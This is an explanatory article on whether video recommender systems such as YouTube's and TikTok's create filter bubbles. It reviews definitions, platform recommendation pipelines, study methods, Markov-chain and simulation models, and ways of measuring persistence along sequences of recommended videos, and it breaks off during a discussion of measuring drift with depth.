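# Do recommender systems create filter bubbles? Evidence from sequences of recommended and watched videos

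## What is a filter bubble, and how does a video platform choose what to show next?

A filter bubble forms when personalised recommendations show a viewer a narrower range of content than the viewer would otherwise see. The American activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser popularised the term in a 2011 book, and people now apply it mostly to social media and to video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok. These platforms use software called recommender systems to choose a few videos to show each person next from a catalogue too large to browse. The software relies heavily on what the person has watched before, so it seems plausible that watching one kind of video brings more of that kind and narrows the range. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, how strongly and for how long, and much of their disagreement is about definitions rather than facts.

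### Pariser's idea and its later definitions

Pariser's founding example came from a search engine. In the spring of 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon rig was spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning women in the American Northeast, yet one got investment information and the other got news. Pariser blamed personalisation and argued that each internet user now lives in a separate universe of information. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, retells the story and objects that Pariser built the idea on anecdotes and never defined it clearly. Bruns also cites three 2018 studies of search and news search that found large overlaps between the results different people received. Search may be a poor guide to video, though, because a query largely determines what a search engine can sensibly return, whereas a video platform has to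 fill its homepage using only information about the viewer.

*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) closely analysed 40 empirical studies and found that researchers use the vague term "filter bubble" for three different phenomena. Some look for narrowing in what the recommender offers, some in what people click and watch, and some in what people want, as when existing preferences harden. Two teams can therefore study the same platform and report opposite results that are both correct.

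In 2022 Lien Michiels and colleagues proposed a testable definition in *What are Filter Bubbles Really?*. Its core, as quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), is "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The decrease may be in any dimension of diversity, such as topic or political leaning, but it must result from choices by those who influence the recommendations. This definition compares a viewer's recommendations with the same viewer's earlier ones, which is easy to measure but can mislead. In an election week, for example, everyone's recommendations may shift towards politics, even without personalisation. A stricter test compares the viewer's recommendations with what the viewer would have seen without personalisation, which researchers must estimate.

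A further choice is whether to look at one viewer or at many. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) separates the diversity within one person's consumption from the diversity between people. Earlier researchers had treated a filter bubble simply as low diversity within each person. The 2024 measure is, roughly, a ratio:

filter bubble effect = diversity between users ÷ diversity within each user

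Suppose everyone on a platform watches the same ten hit songs. The older measure would show a strong bubble because each person's range is tiny, while the ratio would show a weak one because everyone watches the same videos.

Filter bubbles differ from echo chambers, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" in 2001 for a setting in which people mostly meet views they already hold. According to the Reuters Institute's *The truth behind filter bubbles*, an echo chamber overexposes people to news they agree with, while a filter bubble automatically removes news they dislike. Albert and colleagues instead distinguish the terms by who does most of the selecting, the user in an echo chamber or the recommender in a filter bubble. Their distinction is more useful for video because a person who seeks out one party's videos can end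 up with the same watch history as someone the platform steers towards them. Bruns prefers to define both terms by how groups connect and communicate, but this definition fits a video feed badly because a solitary viewer who never comments could not be in a filter bubble under it.

A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that becomes steadily narrower or more extreme as the viewer follows it. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) traces the phrase to *Alice in Wonderland* and dates its use as a metaphor for following one's own investigations online to at least the mid-1990s. A filter bubble doesn't require this progression. Someone can spend years in a bubble of woodworking videos without the recommendations becoming narrower or more extreme.

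### Four claims inside the popular one

When people say that YouTube or TikTok traps its viewers, they usually mean several of the following at once:

1. Recommendations stay on the topic the viewer has just watched.
2. Recommendations match the viewer's politics. (Researchers call such recommendations congenial.)
3. Recommendations grow more extreme with each step.
4. Recommendations stay that way after the viewer's interest has changed.

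Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a platform recommends more bread-baking videos to someone who watches them, that supports the claim about topics but has no bearing on politics. A platform might also recommend mild conservative commentary to a conservative viewer for months, and the videos would match the viewer's politics without becoming more extreme. And a feed could show someone mostly football after three football clips, then drop football after three cookery clips. That feed would follow topics very closely but have almost no lasting effect.

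The claim about topics is the least surprising of the four. As Stray and colleagues remark, recommenders are partly meant to show people more of what they engage with, so the interesting question is how strong the effect is. They also warn against confusing the slant of recommendations with their diversity. A homepage that leans right on average may still include many left-leaning videos, while one with a centrist average may contain only centrist videos.

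### How a platform picks the next video

YouTube has billions of videos, and no model can score all of them each time somebody opens the app. Large recommenders therefore work in stages. The first stage, candidate generation, cuts the catalogue to a manageable pool. The second stage, ranking, scores and sorts the videos in that pool. In its early years, YouTube used clicks as a main signal, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). In 2016, its engineers published an account of a two-stage system of neural networks trained on what people watched. The current system adds a pre-ranking step between the two stages, along with some other phases.

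*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), by a team from YouTube and Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent description of the first stage. PLUM starts from a Gemini language model and treats videos somewhat like words. Software converts each video's content into a short string of codes, and is trained to give more similar codes to videos that people often watch together. The model then takes a viewer's watch history in chronological order, along with information about the viewer and the video now playing, and generates the codes of videos that the viewer may watch next. Those videos join the pool of candidates. In the version tested on data from July 2025, the input had room for roughly the last 100 watches. YouTube uses PLUM for both long videos and Shorts, its short vertical format.

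The team counted how many different videos made up 95% of the recommendations shown. For PLUM, the number was 2.6 times as high as for YouTube's best older model on long videos, and 13 times as high on Shorts. The count combines all viewers, so it can't show whether any one of them is in a filter bubble. A platform can spread its recommendations over many more videos while each person's selection becomes narrower.

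Ranking determines which candidates people see. In an undated summary, YouTube groups its measures under appeal (do viewers choose the video?), engagement (how long do they watch?) and satisfaction (do they like it, or rate it well in a survey?). *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, describes the ranking model for the page on which a video plays. The model estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of showing the candidate videos in order a, where s is the state of the viewer and the candidates. The aim is long-term satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly, so the engineers build a reward from substitutes. They choose from about a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including watch time, survey answers and whether people come back. The system therefore uses watch history twice, to find candidates and to describe the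 viewer when ranking them.

Wang and colleagues also explain why old measurements of YouTube become outdated. Language-model agents now propose changes to the ranking model, including its reward, and test them on live traffic. They run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with about ten at most for human engineers. The gains are small (one new reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%), but a study of YouTube's recommendations describes the system only as it was during the study, and the system may change soon afterward.

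TikTok's design is broadly similar. In an undated introduction, TikTok lists five steps. The system retrieves a large number of eligible videos, predicts how likely the viewer is to like, share, finish or skip each one, and sorts the videos by a combined score. It then replaces some top videos that are too similar to each other, for example because they use the same sound. It also applies further rules at various points, such as keeping videos by under-16s out of the feed.

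### The surfaces

A surface is a place where recommendations appear, and surfaces on the same platform can behave quite differently. The homepage shows recommendations before the viewer has chosen a video. YouTube says on its help pages that the homepage relies primarily on watch history, while the main signal for choosing the next video is the one now playing. On a computer, the sidebar lists suggestions beside the playing video, and the "up next" slot holds the first one. With autoplay on, the player starts that video when the current one ends, so a viewer can watch many videos in a row without clicking.

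Bot studies can measure different things, so their results aren't always interchangeable. A bot that starts a fresh account and keeps following "up next" recommendations mainly measures how YouTube connects one video to another, while a bot that watches fifty videos and then records the homepage measures how YouTube responds to a particular watch history.

Short-video feeds, such as TikTok's For You feed and YouTube Shorts, show one video at a time, and the viewer swipes to get the next. With no list to choose from, the viewer mainly decides how long to stay, so watch time becomes the main signal of interest. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and being in the same country as the video's creator as a weak one. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, contrasts TikTok with social networks where newcomers begin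 by choosing whom to follow. TikTok instead starts by inferring interests from behaviour such as viewing time, which gives users less explicit control. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises an older internal document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. According to that document, the company's primary goal was to increase daily active users, and it treated time spent in the app and repeat visits as the main drivers.

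The surfaces also differ in how easily researchers can establish a base rate, which is the share of some type of content that a platform would recommend to an account with no watch history. A new TikTok user who picks no interests gets a general feed of popular videos, which is a natural baseline. YouTube's homepage shows no recommended videos to a viewer who has switched watch history off and has little earlier history, so researchers have to find a baseline elsewhere.

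### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders cannot inspect the platforms' models, so they study the recommendations instead. A sock puppet is an automated account or browser that imitates a viewer while researchers record what the platform recommends to it. Researchers can make two sock puppets identical except for the videos they have watched, so the cause of any difference in their recommendations is fairly clear. However, bots do not behave like people. Stray and colleagues caution that studies using bots that click at random, or by a rigid rule, can greatly overstate how much extreme content a platform recommends.

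In a panel study, researchers follow consenting people over weeks or months, often through a browser extension that logs what they watch. The behaviour is real, but its causes are harder to identify. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to observational studies in general. Someone who watches a lot of partisan video may have been led to it by recommendations or may have gone looking for it.

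People donate data by requesting a copy of their records from a platform and giving it to researchers. These records can go back years before the study began. They usually list what a person watched but not what else the platform offered. This is a serious gap when studying YouTube's homepage, which offers many videos at once, and a smaller one when studying a feed that shows one video at a time.

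Experiments randomly assign people to different recommendations and compare the groups. This is the best way to show that recommendations change what people watch or think. Platforms routinely run such tests, but Pappalardo and colleagues point out that outside researchers rarely get access to the results.

Data on recommended or watched videos often take the form of a sequence. A Markov chain is a simple model for such a sequence, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. If the states are types of video, the self-transition probability of a type is the chance that the next video is of the same type as the current one. For example, if 70 of every 100 recommendations after a cooking video are for cooking, the self-transition probability of cooking is 0.7. That is a large increase if a fresh account would get 5% cooking anyway, but a small one if it would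 get 65%. Ignoring everything before the current video is a reasonable approximation for a new account following "up next". It is a poor one for the homepage of somebody who has used YouTube for years, because even the candidate stage can draw on about a hundred earlier watches.

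## Why would watching one kind of video bring more of the same?

When a recommender bases its predictions on watch history and the viewer accepts them, a feedback loop forms. Each video watched makes the recommender more likely to suggest similar ones, and watching those adds more of the same to the history. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) reduces this loop to a model simple enough to solve by hand. The paper also reports an experiment with bots on YouTube in February and March 2022, in which watching a few videos was enough to change the homepage, but the model does not depend on that result.

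### A recommender with a memory of ten videos

The model's catalogue has 1,000 videos, 100 of type B and 900 of type A. B can be thought of as children's videos and A as videos for adults. The recommender keeps a list of the last ten videos each viewer watched, and the chance that it offers a B video equals B's share of that list. If three of the last ten were B videos, the next is a B with probability 0.3. The viewer always watches the video offered, which then replaces the oldest one on the list.

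The simulation gave each of 100 viewers a starting list of ten videos drawn at random from the catalogue. Nine videos in ten are type A, so the chance that a starting list contains no B videos is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. This happened to 31 of the 100 viewers, who could never see a B video. The others started with a mixture, which doesn't last because a run of B videos makes further B videos more likely, while a run of A videos pushes the last B off the list permanently. Eventually, every viewer sees either only B videos or none.

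This is an absorbing Markov chain, a process with states it can enter but never leave. The state is the whole list of ten rather than just the current video. Le Merrer and colleagues call the B-only state a rabbit hole, but "filter bubble" is the better name because nothing in that state grows more extreme.

### What decides where a viewer ends up

The paper doesn't work out the odds for an individual viewer, but they follow from its rules. (The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of random recommendations apply the authors' model and are not their results.)

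Give each place on the list a weight, from w₁ for the newest video to w₁₀ for the oldest, and add up the weights of the places that hold B videos. The aim is to choose weights that keep this total the same, on average, from one video to the next. Each new video moves a B video one place down the list, which costs the total wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁. But that B video also adds one tenth to the chance that the new video is a B, and this is worth w₁ ÷ 10. Gains and losses cancel if every step down the list costs exactly w₁ ÷ 10, including the last step off the end. The weights must therefore fall evenly, in the proportions 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. These numbers add up to 55, so:

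chance of ending with only B = (10x₁ + 9x₂ + 8x₃ + … + 1x₁₀) ÷ 55

Here x₁ is 1 if the newest video is a B and 0 if it is an A, x₂ is defined the same way for the next newest, and so on. The formula gives the probability of ending with only B because the weighted total must end at 1 (only B) or 0 (no B) and doesn't change on average along the way. If the total is 0.3 today, it must end at 1 in 30% of cases.

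The newest video counts for 10/55, or 18%, and the oldest for 1/55, or 2%. Two viewers can therefore have the same chance of a B video next and very different prospects:

| B videos among the last ten | Chance that the next video is a B | Chance of ending with only B |
|---|---|---|
| One, the newest | 10% | 18% |
| One, the oldest | 10% | 2% |
| The newest five | 50% | 73% |
| The oldest five | 50% | 27% |

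The recommender ignores the order of the list, but order still matters because a more recent video stays on the list longer and has more chances to bring in others like it. By the same arithmetic, if someone with ten B videos on the list searches for three A videos in a row, the chance of ending with only A videos rises from zero to 27/55, or 49%.

Starting lists contain 10% B on average, so about 10 viewers in 100 end with only B and about 90 with none. B's share of all viewing stays at 10%, the same as if the recommender ignored viewing history. Personalisation in this model sorts viewers into two groups without promoting or suppressing B overall, so a researcher who measured only B's platform-wide share would find no effect.

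The newest video has less influence when the recommender uses a longer list of past watches. In a list of n videos, the newest counts for 2 ÷ (n + 1), so in a list of 100 (roughly the number of watches that YouTube's PLUM had room for) it counts for only 2%. The drift towards all of one kind of video or none of it also slows by a factor of about 80.

### What a few random recommendations change

The traps in the model are permanent only because the recommender never offers anything unlike the viewer's history. Suppose instead that it draws one recommendation in ten at random from the whole catalogue. The chance that the next video is a B becomes:

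0.9 × (B's share of the last ten) + 0.1 × 0.1

This probability is never 0 or 1. After ten A videos there is still a 1% chance of a B, and after ten B videos there is a 9% chance of an A, so no state is permanent any more.

Viewers can still stay with one kind of video for a long time. A viewer whose list holds only A videos waits 100 videos on average for a B, while one whose list holds only B videos waits about 11 for an A. A single video of the other kind usually drops off the list without changing much. For a viewer who starts with ten B videos, the chance of a B is 91% for the next video, about 43% for the fiftieth and about 23% for the hundredth, compared with a base rate of 10%.

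Real viewers also find videos for themselves. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that viewers always follow recommendations, and justify this by citing YouTube's product chief, who said in 2018 that around 70% of viewing comes from recommendations. If viewers chose the other 30% according to a fixed taste for one B video in ten, the excess of B over its base rate would halve about every 11 videos, rather than about every 37 with one random recommendation in ten. Le Merrer and colleagues call their model an extreme case, and how long its bubbles last depends heavily on how often the next video is chosen independently of viewing history.

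### Narrowing without a recommender

Viewers might also narrow their own choices. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, start from the fact that people can't be sure they will enjoy a film until they have seen it. Similar films tend to please the same person, so each film someone watches is also evidence about others like it. In their model, people pick the film with the greatest appeal:

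appeal = expected enjoyment − ½ × γ × uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance of the person's belief about the film, and γ (gamma) measures how much the person dislikes risk.

The paper's example has four films. Film 0 resembles films 1 and 3 more than it resembles film 2, and the viewer at first expects the same value from all four. The viewer then watches film 0 and likes it, getting a value of 0.5. The viewer now expects 0.25 from each of films 1 and 3 but only 0.125 from film 2, and so next picks one of the two films more similar to film 0.

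If film 0 disappoints, with a value of −0.5, the expected values become −0.25 for films 1 and 3 and −0.125 for film 2, so a viewer who doesn't mind risk picks film 2. But watching film 0 also reduced the uncertainty about films 1 and 3 from 1 to 0.75, while film 2's fell only to 0.94. If γ is above 4/3, the viewer picks film 1 or 3, despite its similarity to the film that disappointed, because its value is less uncertain.

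Aridor and colleagues then simulated people choosing 20 items each from a catalogue of 200. Without recommendations, consecutive choices tended to become more similar over time. The effect was stronger when similar items were closer in value and when people were more averse to risk, and it disappeared when similarity carried no information about value. Recommendations reduced the narrowing because people learned from them about good items in parts of the catalogue they hadn't tried.

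Among simulated people who didn't mind risk and got no recommendations, those with less varied choices tended to be better off. They had found something they liked and stayed near it, while people who were disappointed switched to something different.

However, the recommender in this model is unusually helpful. It accurately reports how much people in general value every item and leaves all 200 items available. The model therefore gives a reason why recommendations might widen someone's choices, but it leaves out the filtering that worried Pariser.

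### The MovieLens evidence

Aridor and colleagues built their model to explain a surprising result from MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) followed its users over time and used descriptive tags to measure how similar their films were. According to a summary by GroupLens (2014), the research group that runs the site, the researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, because early ratings often cover films people saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. People who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed the "following" group, and people who never took any formed the "ignoring" group.

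The films that MovieLens recommended and the films that its users rated both became slightly more similar over time. But the range of films narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for users who ignored them, and those who followed them also gave their films higher ratings. This fits the idea that people narrow their own choices and that a recommender can slow the process.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations. Those who did may be more curious than those who never did, and curious people might narrow less on any website. If a filter bubble means that a person's recommendations become less varied over time, MovieLens did create a mild one, even though the people who relied on it most watched a wider range than those who ignored it.

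A later experiment on MovieLens dealt with self-selection, though for a different question. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each of more than 1,000 users and randomly divided each user's list into three sets. For six months the site recommended films from one set only. The researchers surveyed users about that set and a second one, so that users had to think about the second set's films without getting a recommendation. They neither recommended nor asked about films in the third set.

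People watched 1.2% of the films in the untouched set, 1.4% of those they had only thought about and 3.0% of those the site recommended. Being reminded that a film exists therefore accounts for little of the effect. The surveys suggest that the information in a recommendation accounts for more. When people were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. In a newer account of the experiment, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) add that information matters most for less experienced users.

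In the experiment, watching a film seemed to change people's beliefs about similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. This tested one step in the argument, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's range narrowed. If a recommender persuades someone to watch one cookery video, that person becomes more certain about other cookery videos and more likely to choose them, whatever the recommender does next. The viewer's own feedback loop can therefore run alongside the recommender's, and the two are hard to tell apart from a list of watched videos alone.

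### Narrower, or more alike?

Feedback loops can also make different people's viewing more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. In the ten-video model, though, the audience splits as each viewer's range shrinks. If the recommender gives each viewer 50 videos, two viewers in the B-only state will have about half of them in common, and two in the A-only state will have about one in eighteen in common. A viewer in the A-only state and a viewer in the B-only state will have none in common.

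A different loop appears when engineers retrain a recommender on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 people who chose one item per round while new items kept arriving. They measured how much each person's items overlapped with those of the most similar other person, and compared this with the overlap that perfect recommendations would produce. When they trained the recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above that level and then fell back. When they retrained it every round, the overlap kept rising, with no matching gain in how much people liked their items. This happened with every type of recommender they tried except random choice.

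Chaney and colleagues conclude that retraining pushes people towards a narrower range of items, but overlap between people can't show that any individual's range has narrowed. Two people could start out watching wide but different ranges of videos and end up watching the same wide range. Their overlap would rise without either person's range narrowing.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* separates the two effects in a simulation of 1,000 people over 100 rounds. Each person has a favourite point on a scale of genres and gets more from items that are good and close to that point, but can judge quality and genre only roughly. Recommenders based on past viewing moved everybody towards the most popular genres, and people became more alike. The average range of genres one person watched hardly changed, but people with unusual tastes watched a wider range than before and people with common tastes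 watched a narrower one.

The same simulation helps explain when information widens people's choices. People ventured further from their favourite genre when they learned the true quality of every item, but stayed closer to it and chose from a narrower range when they learned the true genre instead. Aridor and colleagues' recommender provides something like quality, namely how much people in general value an item, and it also widens choices. A recommender that mainly shows viewers which items match their tastes may narrow their choices.

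### Viewers made from language models

The rule a simulation uses for how people choose strongly affects its result. In Le Merrer and colleagues' simulation, viewers accept every recommendation and end up locked in. Recommendations broaden viewers' choices in Aridor and colleagues' simulation, where viewers weigh honest advice against their own experience. Both results are correct under their assumptions. Simulations like these can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce narrowing, but we need observation to establish whether real viewers and platforms behave that way.

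Recent simulations replace the fixed rule with a language model that simulates the viewer. In *SimTok*, Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such viewers five short videos per round from a catalogue of over 4,000 from a large Chinese platform. The recommender learned from their likes, comments and skips. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a viewer's videos are concentrated in a few categories. Entropy fell sharply in the first few rounds. It then partly recovered when the prompts gave the viewers motives such as entertainment or finding information, but stayed low when the prompts gave them personality traits instead.

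*SimTok* also has a weak test for who is in a filter bubble. It counts viewers as inside one if they have seen fewer categories than the median viewer, so at most half the viewers can be inside, however narrow the feed becomes. The simulated viewers also read titles, tags and categories instead of watching videos. *PersonaAct* (2026) criticises simulations of this kind because text leaves out the sights and sounds that hold people's attention in short videos. This omission is serious because the feed's main signal is how long someone keeps watching.

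In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the instructions given to simulated people change what they are recommended. They ran the same 200 simulated people through eight rounds twice, first telling them to try things outside their taste and then telling them to rely on the recommender. They divided the number of categories recommended in the first run by the number recommended in the second. A ratio near 1 means that exploring achieves little, which they interpret as a sign of a severe bubble. In one comparison using film data, telling the simulated people to explore preserved more variety than switching to a different recommender did.

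Feng and colleagues also found that adding a few random recommendations didn't weaken the filter bubble. This can be consistent with the ten-video model, where random draws make every state temporary, because the two measure different things. If random recommendations increase variety by the same proportion for explorers and for everyone else, the ratio between the two groups stays the same even though everybody sees a wider range.

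The largest of these simulations, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared older recommenders with generative ones, the kind YouTube now uses. Generative recommenders, such as PLUM, write out the codes of the items to recommend. The study used 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys, and retrained each recommender over 15 cycles. It used simulation partly because a comparable study of real people would be hard to control, since the recommenders keep changing what people see and so what they do next.

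The generative recommenders generally preserved a wider range for each shopper, and shoppers became alike more slowly under them, though the codes they generated still became more concentrated. Larger models kept more variety. Codes based on which items people choose together narrowed the range more than codes based on what the items are. PLUM's codes use both kinds of information, and people choose videos differently from products like staplers, so the result doesn't settle whether YouTube's newer design has made its recommendations broader or narrower.

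## How is persistence measured along a sequence of videos?

Persistence means how strongly recommendations stay with one type of content beyond its base rate, and for how many steps. To measure it, researchers record a browsing sequence, which is the ordered list of videos a person or bot watches, with the recommendations shown at each step. They sort the videos into types, such as music or far-right politics, and reduce the sequence to a number. Different measures capture different properties of a sequence, so two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same recording.

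### Share and entropy

The simplest measure is the share of one type, G, among the recommendations at a given step:

share of G at step t = G videos recommended at step t ÷ all videos recommended at step t

Suppose a sidebar lists 20 videos and 15 of them are G, so the share is 75%. If a fresh account would get five G videos, the base rate is 25% and the excess share is 50 percentage points. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) ran bots on YouTube in early 2023 and tracked the share of far-right videos from step to step.

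A share covers only the type that researchers chose to look for. Far-right videos might disappear from someone's recommendations because gardening has replaced everything else, including ordinary news. Entropy covers all the types at once:

entropy = −(q₁ × log₂ q₁ + q₂ × log₂ q₂ + …)

Here q₁ is the share of the first type, q₂ the share of the second, and so on. Entropy is 0 bits when every video is of the same type and 3 bits when eight types are equally common. Feng and colleagues list two simpler measures: the number of different categories shown, divided by the number in the catalogue, and the share of the most common category. Unlike entropy, a count of categories gives one cookery video as much weight as fifty. Researchers can also calculate any of these measures over a sliding window, as *PersonaAct* does with windows of 50 videos, to see when the narrowing happens.

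Entropy depends heavily on whether researchers count individual videos or categories. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes & Bubbles*, started from several hundred YouTube videos in 2019, without any watch history. For each video, they mapped the recommendations up to three steps away and simulated 100,000 random walks of up to 20 steps through the resulting network. Entropy over individual videos tended to be higher in smaller networks (correlation with network size −0.71), while entropy over YouTube's categories tended to be higher in larger ones (+0.45). A viewer in a small network could therefore see many different videos on few topics. Six people then rated sets of recommendations without knowing anything about them, and found those from the networks with high video entropy the most alike.

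The method may explain part of this result. A long walk can continue only through videos whose recommendations the team collected, and a small, densely linked network has more links back to those videos.

### The same videos in a different order

Share and entropy ignore order. Take an invented sequence of twelve videos, in which O stands for any other type:

G G G G O G G G O O G G

Nine of the twelve are G, so the share is 0.75 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. To see whether one G tends to bring another, researchers calculate the self-transition probability:

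p = number of times a G follows a G ÷ number of Gs that have a next video

Eight of the nine Gs have a next video, and in six cases it is another G, so p = 6/8 = 0.75. This equals the share of Gs, so the order shows no persistence beyond what nine Gs in twelve videos would produce. If all nine Gs came first and the three Os last, the share and the entropy would stay the same, but p would rise to 8/9.

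| | Original order | All Gs first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of G | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Chance of a G after a G (p) | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Mean run of Gs, 1 ÷ (1 − p) | 4 videos | 9 videos |
| Chance of a G after an O | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0 |

The formula for the mean run assumes that every G has the same chance of being followed by another. In the original order, the three runs of Gs last four, three and two videos, an average of three. The formula gives four because the recording stops during the last run, which might have continued.

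Concentration and stickiness can therefore occur separately. If a feed gives someone 75% gardening videos for a year, when a fresh account would get 2%, the viewer is in a severe filter bubble. But if the videos come in random order, the sequence shows no stickiness, because gardening's self-transition probability is 0.75, the same as its share. A feed that shows ten cookery videos, then ten football videos, then ten music videos is very sticky, but it isn't narrow overall if the topics appear in the same proportions as a fresh account would get.

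Researchers judge concentration by comparing the share with the base rate, and stickiness by comparing p with the share in the same sequence, for example by shuffling the videos and recalculating p. The twelve videos above can be arranged in 220 different orders. In 136 of them p is at least 0.75, so the original order is unremarkable. Only four give a p of 8/9 or more, so a sequence with all the Gs first is unlikely to arise by chance.

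### The transition matrix and its steady state

A transition matrix extends the self-transition probability to every pair of types:

P(i→j) = number of times type j follows type i ÷ number of times any type follows type i

The diagonal of the transition matrix holds the self-transition probabilities, and the other cells hold the probabilities of moving from one type of video to another. Huang and Yang (2024), in *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, built such a matrix from 1.7 million pairs of a seed video and its "up next" video, which date from 2019 and involve no watch history. The matrix needn't be symmetrical. In this one, an entertainment video followed a news video 18% of the time, while a news video followed an entertainment video 3% of the time. Huang and Yang resampled their data 1,000 times to estimate how precise the self-transition probabilities were.

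Applying the matrix again and again eventually gives a mixture that no longer changes, called the steady state. With two types, the steady state has a simple formula:

long-run share of G = P(O→G) ÷ (P(O→G) + P(G→O))

For the original twelve videos, this gives 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.25) = 0.73, close to the actual share. With all the Gs first, it gives 0 because no O is followed by a G. The matrix therefore predicts that a viewer who reaches an O will never see a G again, but this prediction is based on only the two Os that have a next video.

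Huang and Yang caution that their steady state shows only how likely one category is relative to another, not the actual chance that people will come across either. The steady state describes someone who follows "up next" recommendations indefinitely while YouTube learns nothing about them.

The matrix also gives a measure of stickiness that doesn't depend on how common a type is:

stickiness = P(G→G) − P(O→G)

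This number is 0 when the last video makes no difference to the next. It is 0.08 for the original order and 0.89 when all the Gs come first. It also determines how fast the seed's effect on a chain fades, because each step multiplies the gap between the current chance of a G and the long-run share of Gs by this number.

### Broad and narrow labels

All these results depend on how researchers divide videos into types. Suppose 20% of a fresh account's recommendations are sport and 1% are tennis, and after a tennis video these shares rise to 70% and 40%. The broad label, sport, looks more persistent by self-transition probability (0.7 against 0.4), but the narrow label, tennis, looks more persistent by increase over the base rate (40 times as common, against 3.5 times for sport). Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Sukiennik, Gao and Li that filter bubbles look stronger as the classification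 gets finer.

Huang and Yang tested how regrouping YouTube's 15 categories changes the results. Entertainment's long-run share is 16% under YouTube's own label and 55% when the label also covers film, comedy, games, music and sport. A broader label should give a larger share, but the separate long-run shares of those six categories add up to 61%, not 55%.

Merging other categories can change a category's long-run share even if its own definition stays the same. When Huang and Yang merged everything except news and entertainment into a single group, the long-run share of news rose from 5% to 11%, though no recommendation had changed. A merged group's transition probabilities are averages over everything in it, and they give most weight to the kinds of video that were common among the seeds, which may not be the kinds a long chain would visit most.

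Labels can also create apparent persistence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video the political score of its channel, which they acknowledge isn't entirely accurate because a channel's videos can differ. If "up next" often recommends another video from the same channel, consecutive videos will often get the same score, even when one is about tax policy and the other about fishing.

### When more than the last video matters

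A transition matrix assumes that the next video depends only on the current one. One way to check this is to ask how likely another G is after several in a row:

chance after M in a row = sequences whose first M + 1 videos are all G ÷ sequences whose first M videos are all G

*Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021) used this measure for videos related to incels, an online community of men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. If only the type of the last video mattered, the chance would be the same for every M. If the chance rises with M, the obvious interpretation is that the recommender is learning from what the viewer watches.

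But the chance can also rise without any learning. Suppose half of all G seeds belong to a tight cluster, where 90% of recommendations are G, and the other half belong to a loose one, where 30% are. Chains stay in their cluster as long as they show G videos, and each recommendation depends only on the current video. The chance of another G is then 60% after one G, 75% after two, 84% after three and 88% after four, because the chains still showing G are increasingly the ones that started in the tight cluster. Papadamou's chains were random walks through a fixed network of recommendations, so a rise in the chance along them reflects this sorting rather than a response to the viewer.

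Papadamou also calculated the chance of meeting at least one more such video in the remaining steps of a five-step walk. This chance is easy to misread because it grows with the length of the walk. If 5% of recommendations are G and their order is random, the chance of at least one G recommendation is 23% in five steps and 64% in twenty.

The opposite error is to miss a memory that exists. The recommender with a memory of ten videos described earlier is an example, in the version that draws one recommendation in ten at random. Type B makes up 10% of the catalogue. Over a long run, a B follows another B 53% of the time and follows an A about 5% of the time. A transition matrix built from these two numbers predicts that the chance of another B is back to about 10% ten videos after a B. The true chance is still 53%, because each B stays on the list for ten videos and raises the chance of a B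 equally at every step. A researcher who looked only at pairs of neighbouring videos would conclude that the effect of a B halves in less than one video.

### Drift with depth

None of the measures so far can show whether recommendations become more extreme. For that, researchers need a score for each video, such as a position on a political scale, and they fit a line:

score at step t = α + β × t

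The slope β is the average change in the score per video. In a rabbit hole towards more extreme content, the score moves steadily away from the centre. A straight line can miss a movement that reverses, such as when videos grow more extreme for 20 steps and milder for the next 20.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a variant of this method. They gave several bots the same 60 videos from a real person's history. A control bot then watched that person's next 60 videos, while counterfactual bots followed a fixed rule, such as always taking "up next". At each step, the researchers subtracted the counterfactual bot's score from the control's and related the gap to depth:

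gap at step t = α + β × t + terms for the centrist, right-wing and far-right videos in the history

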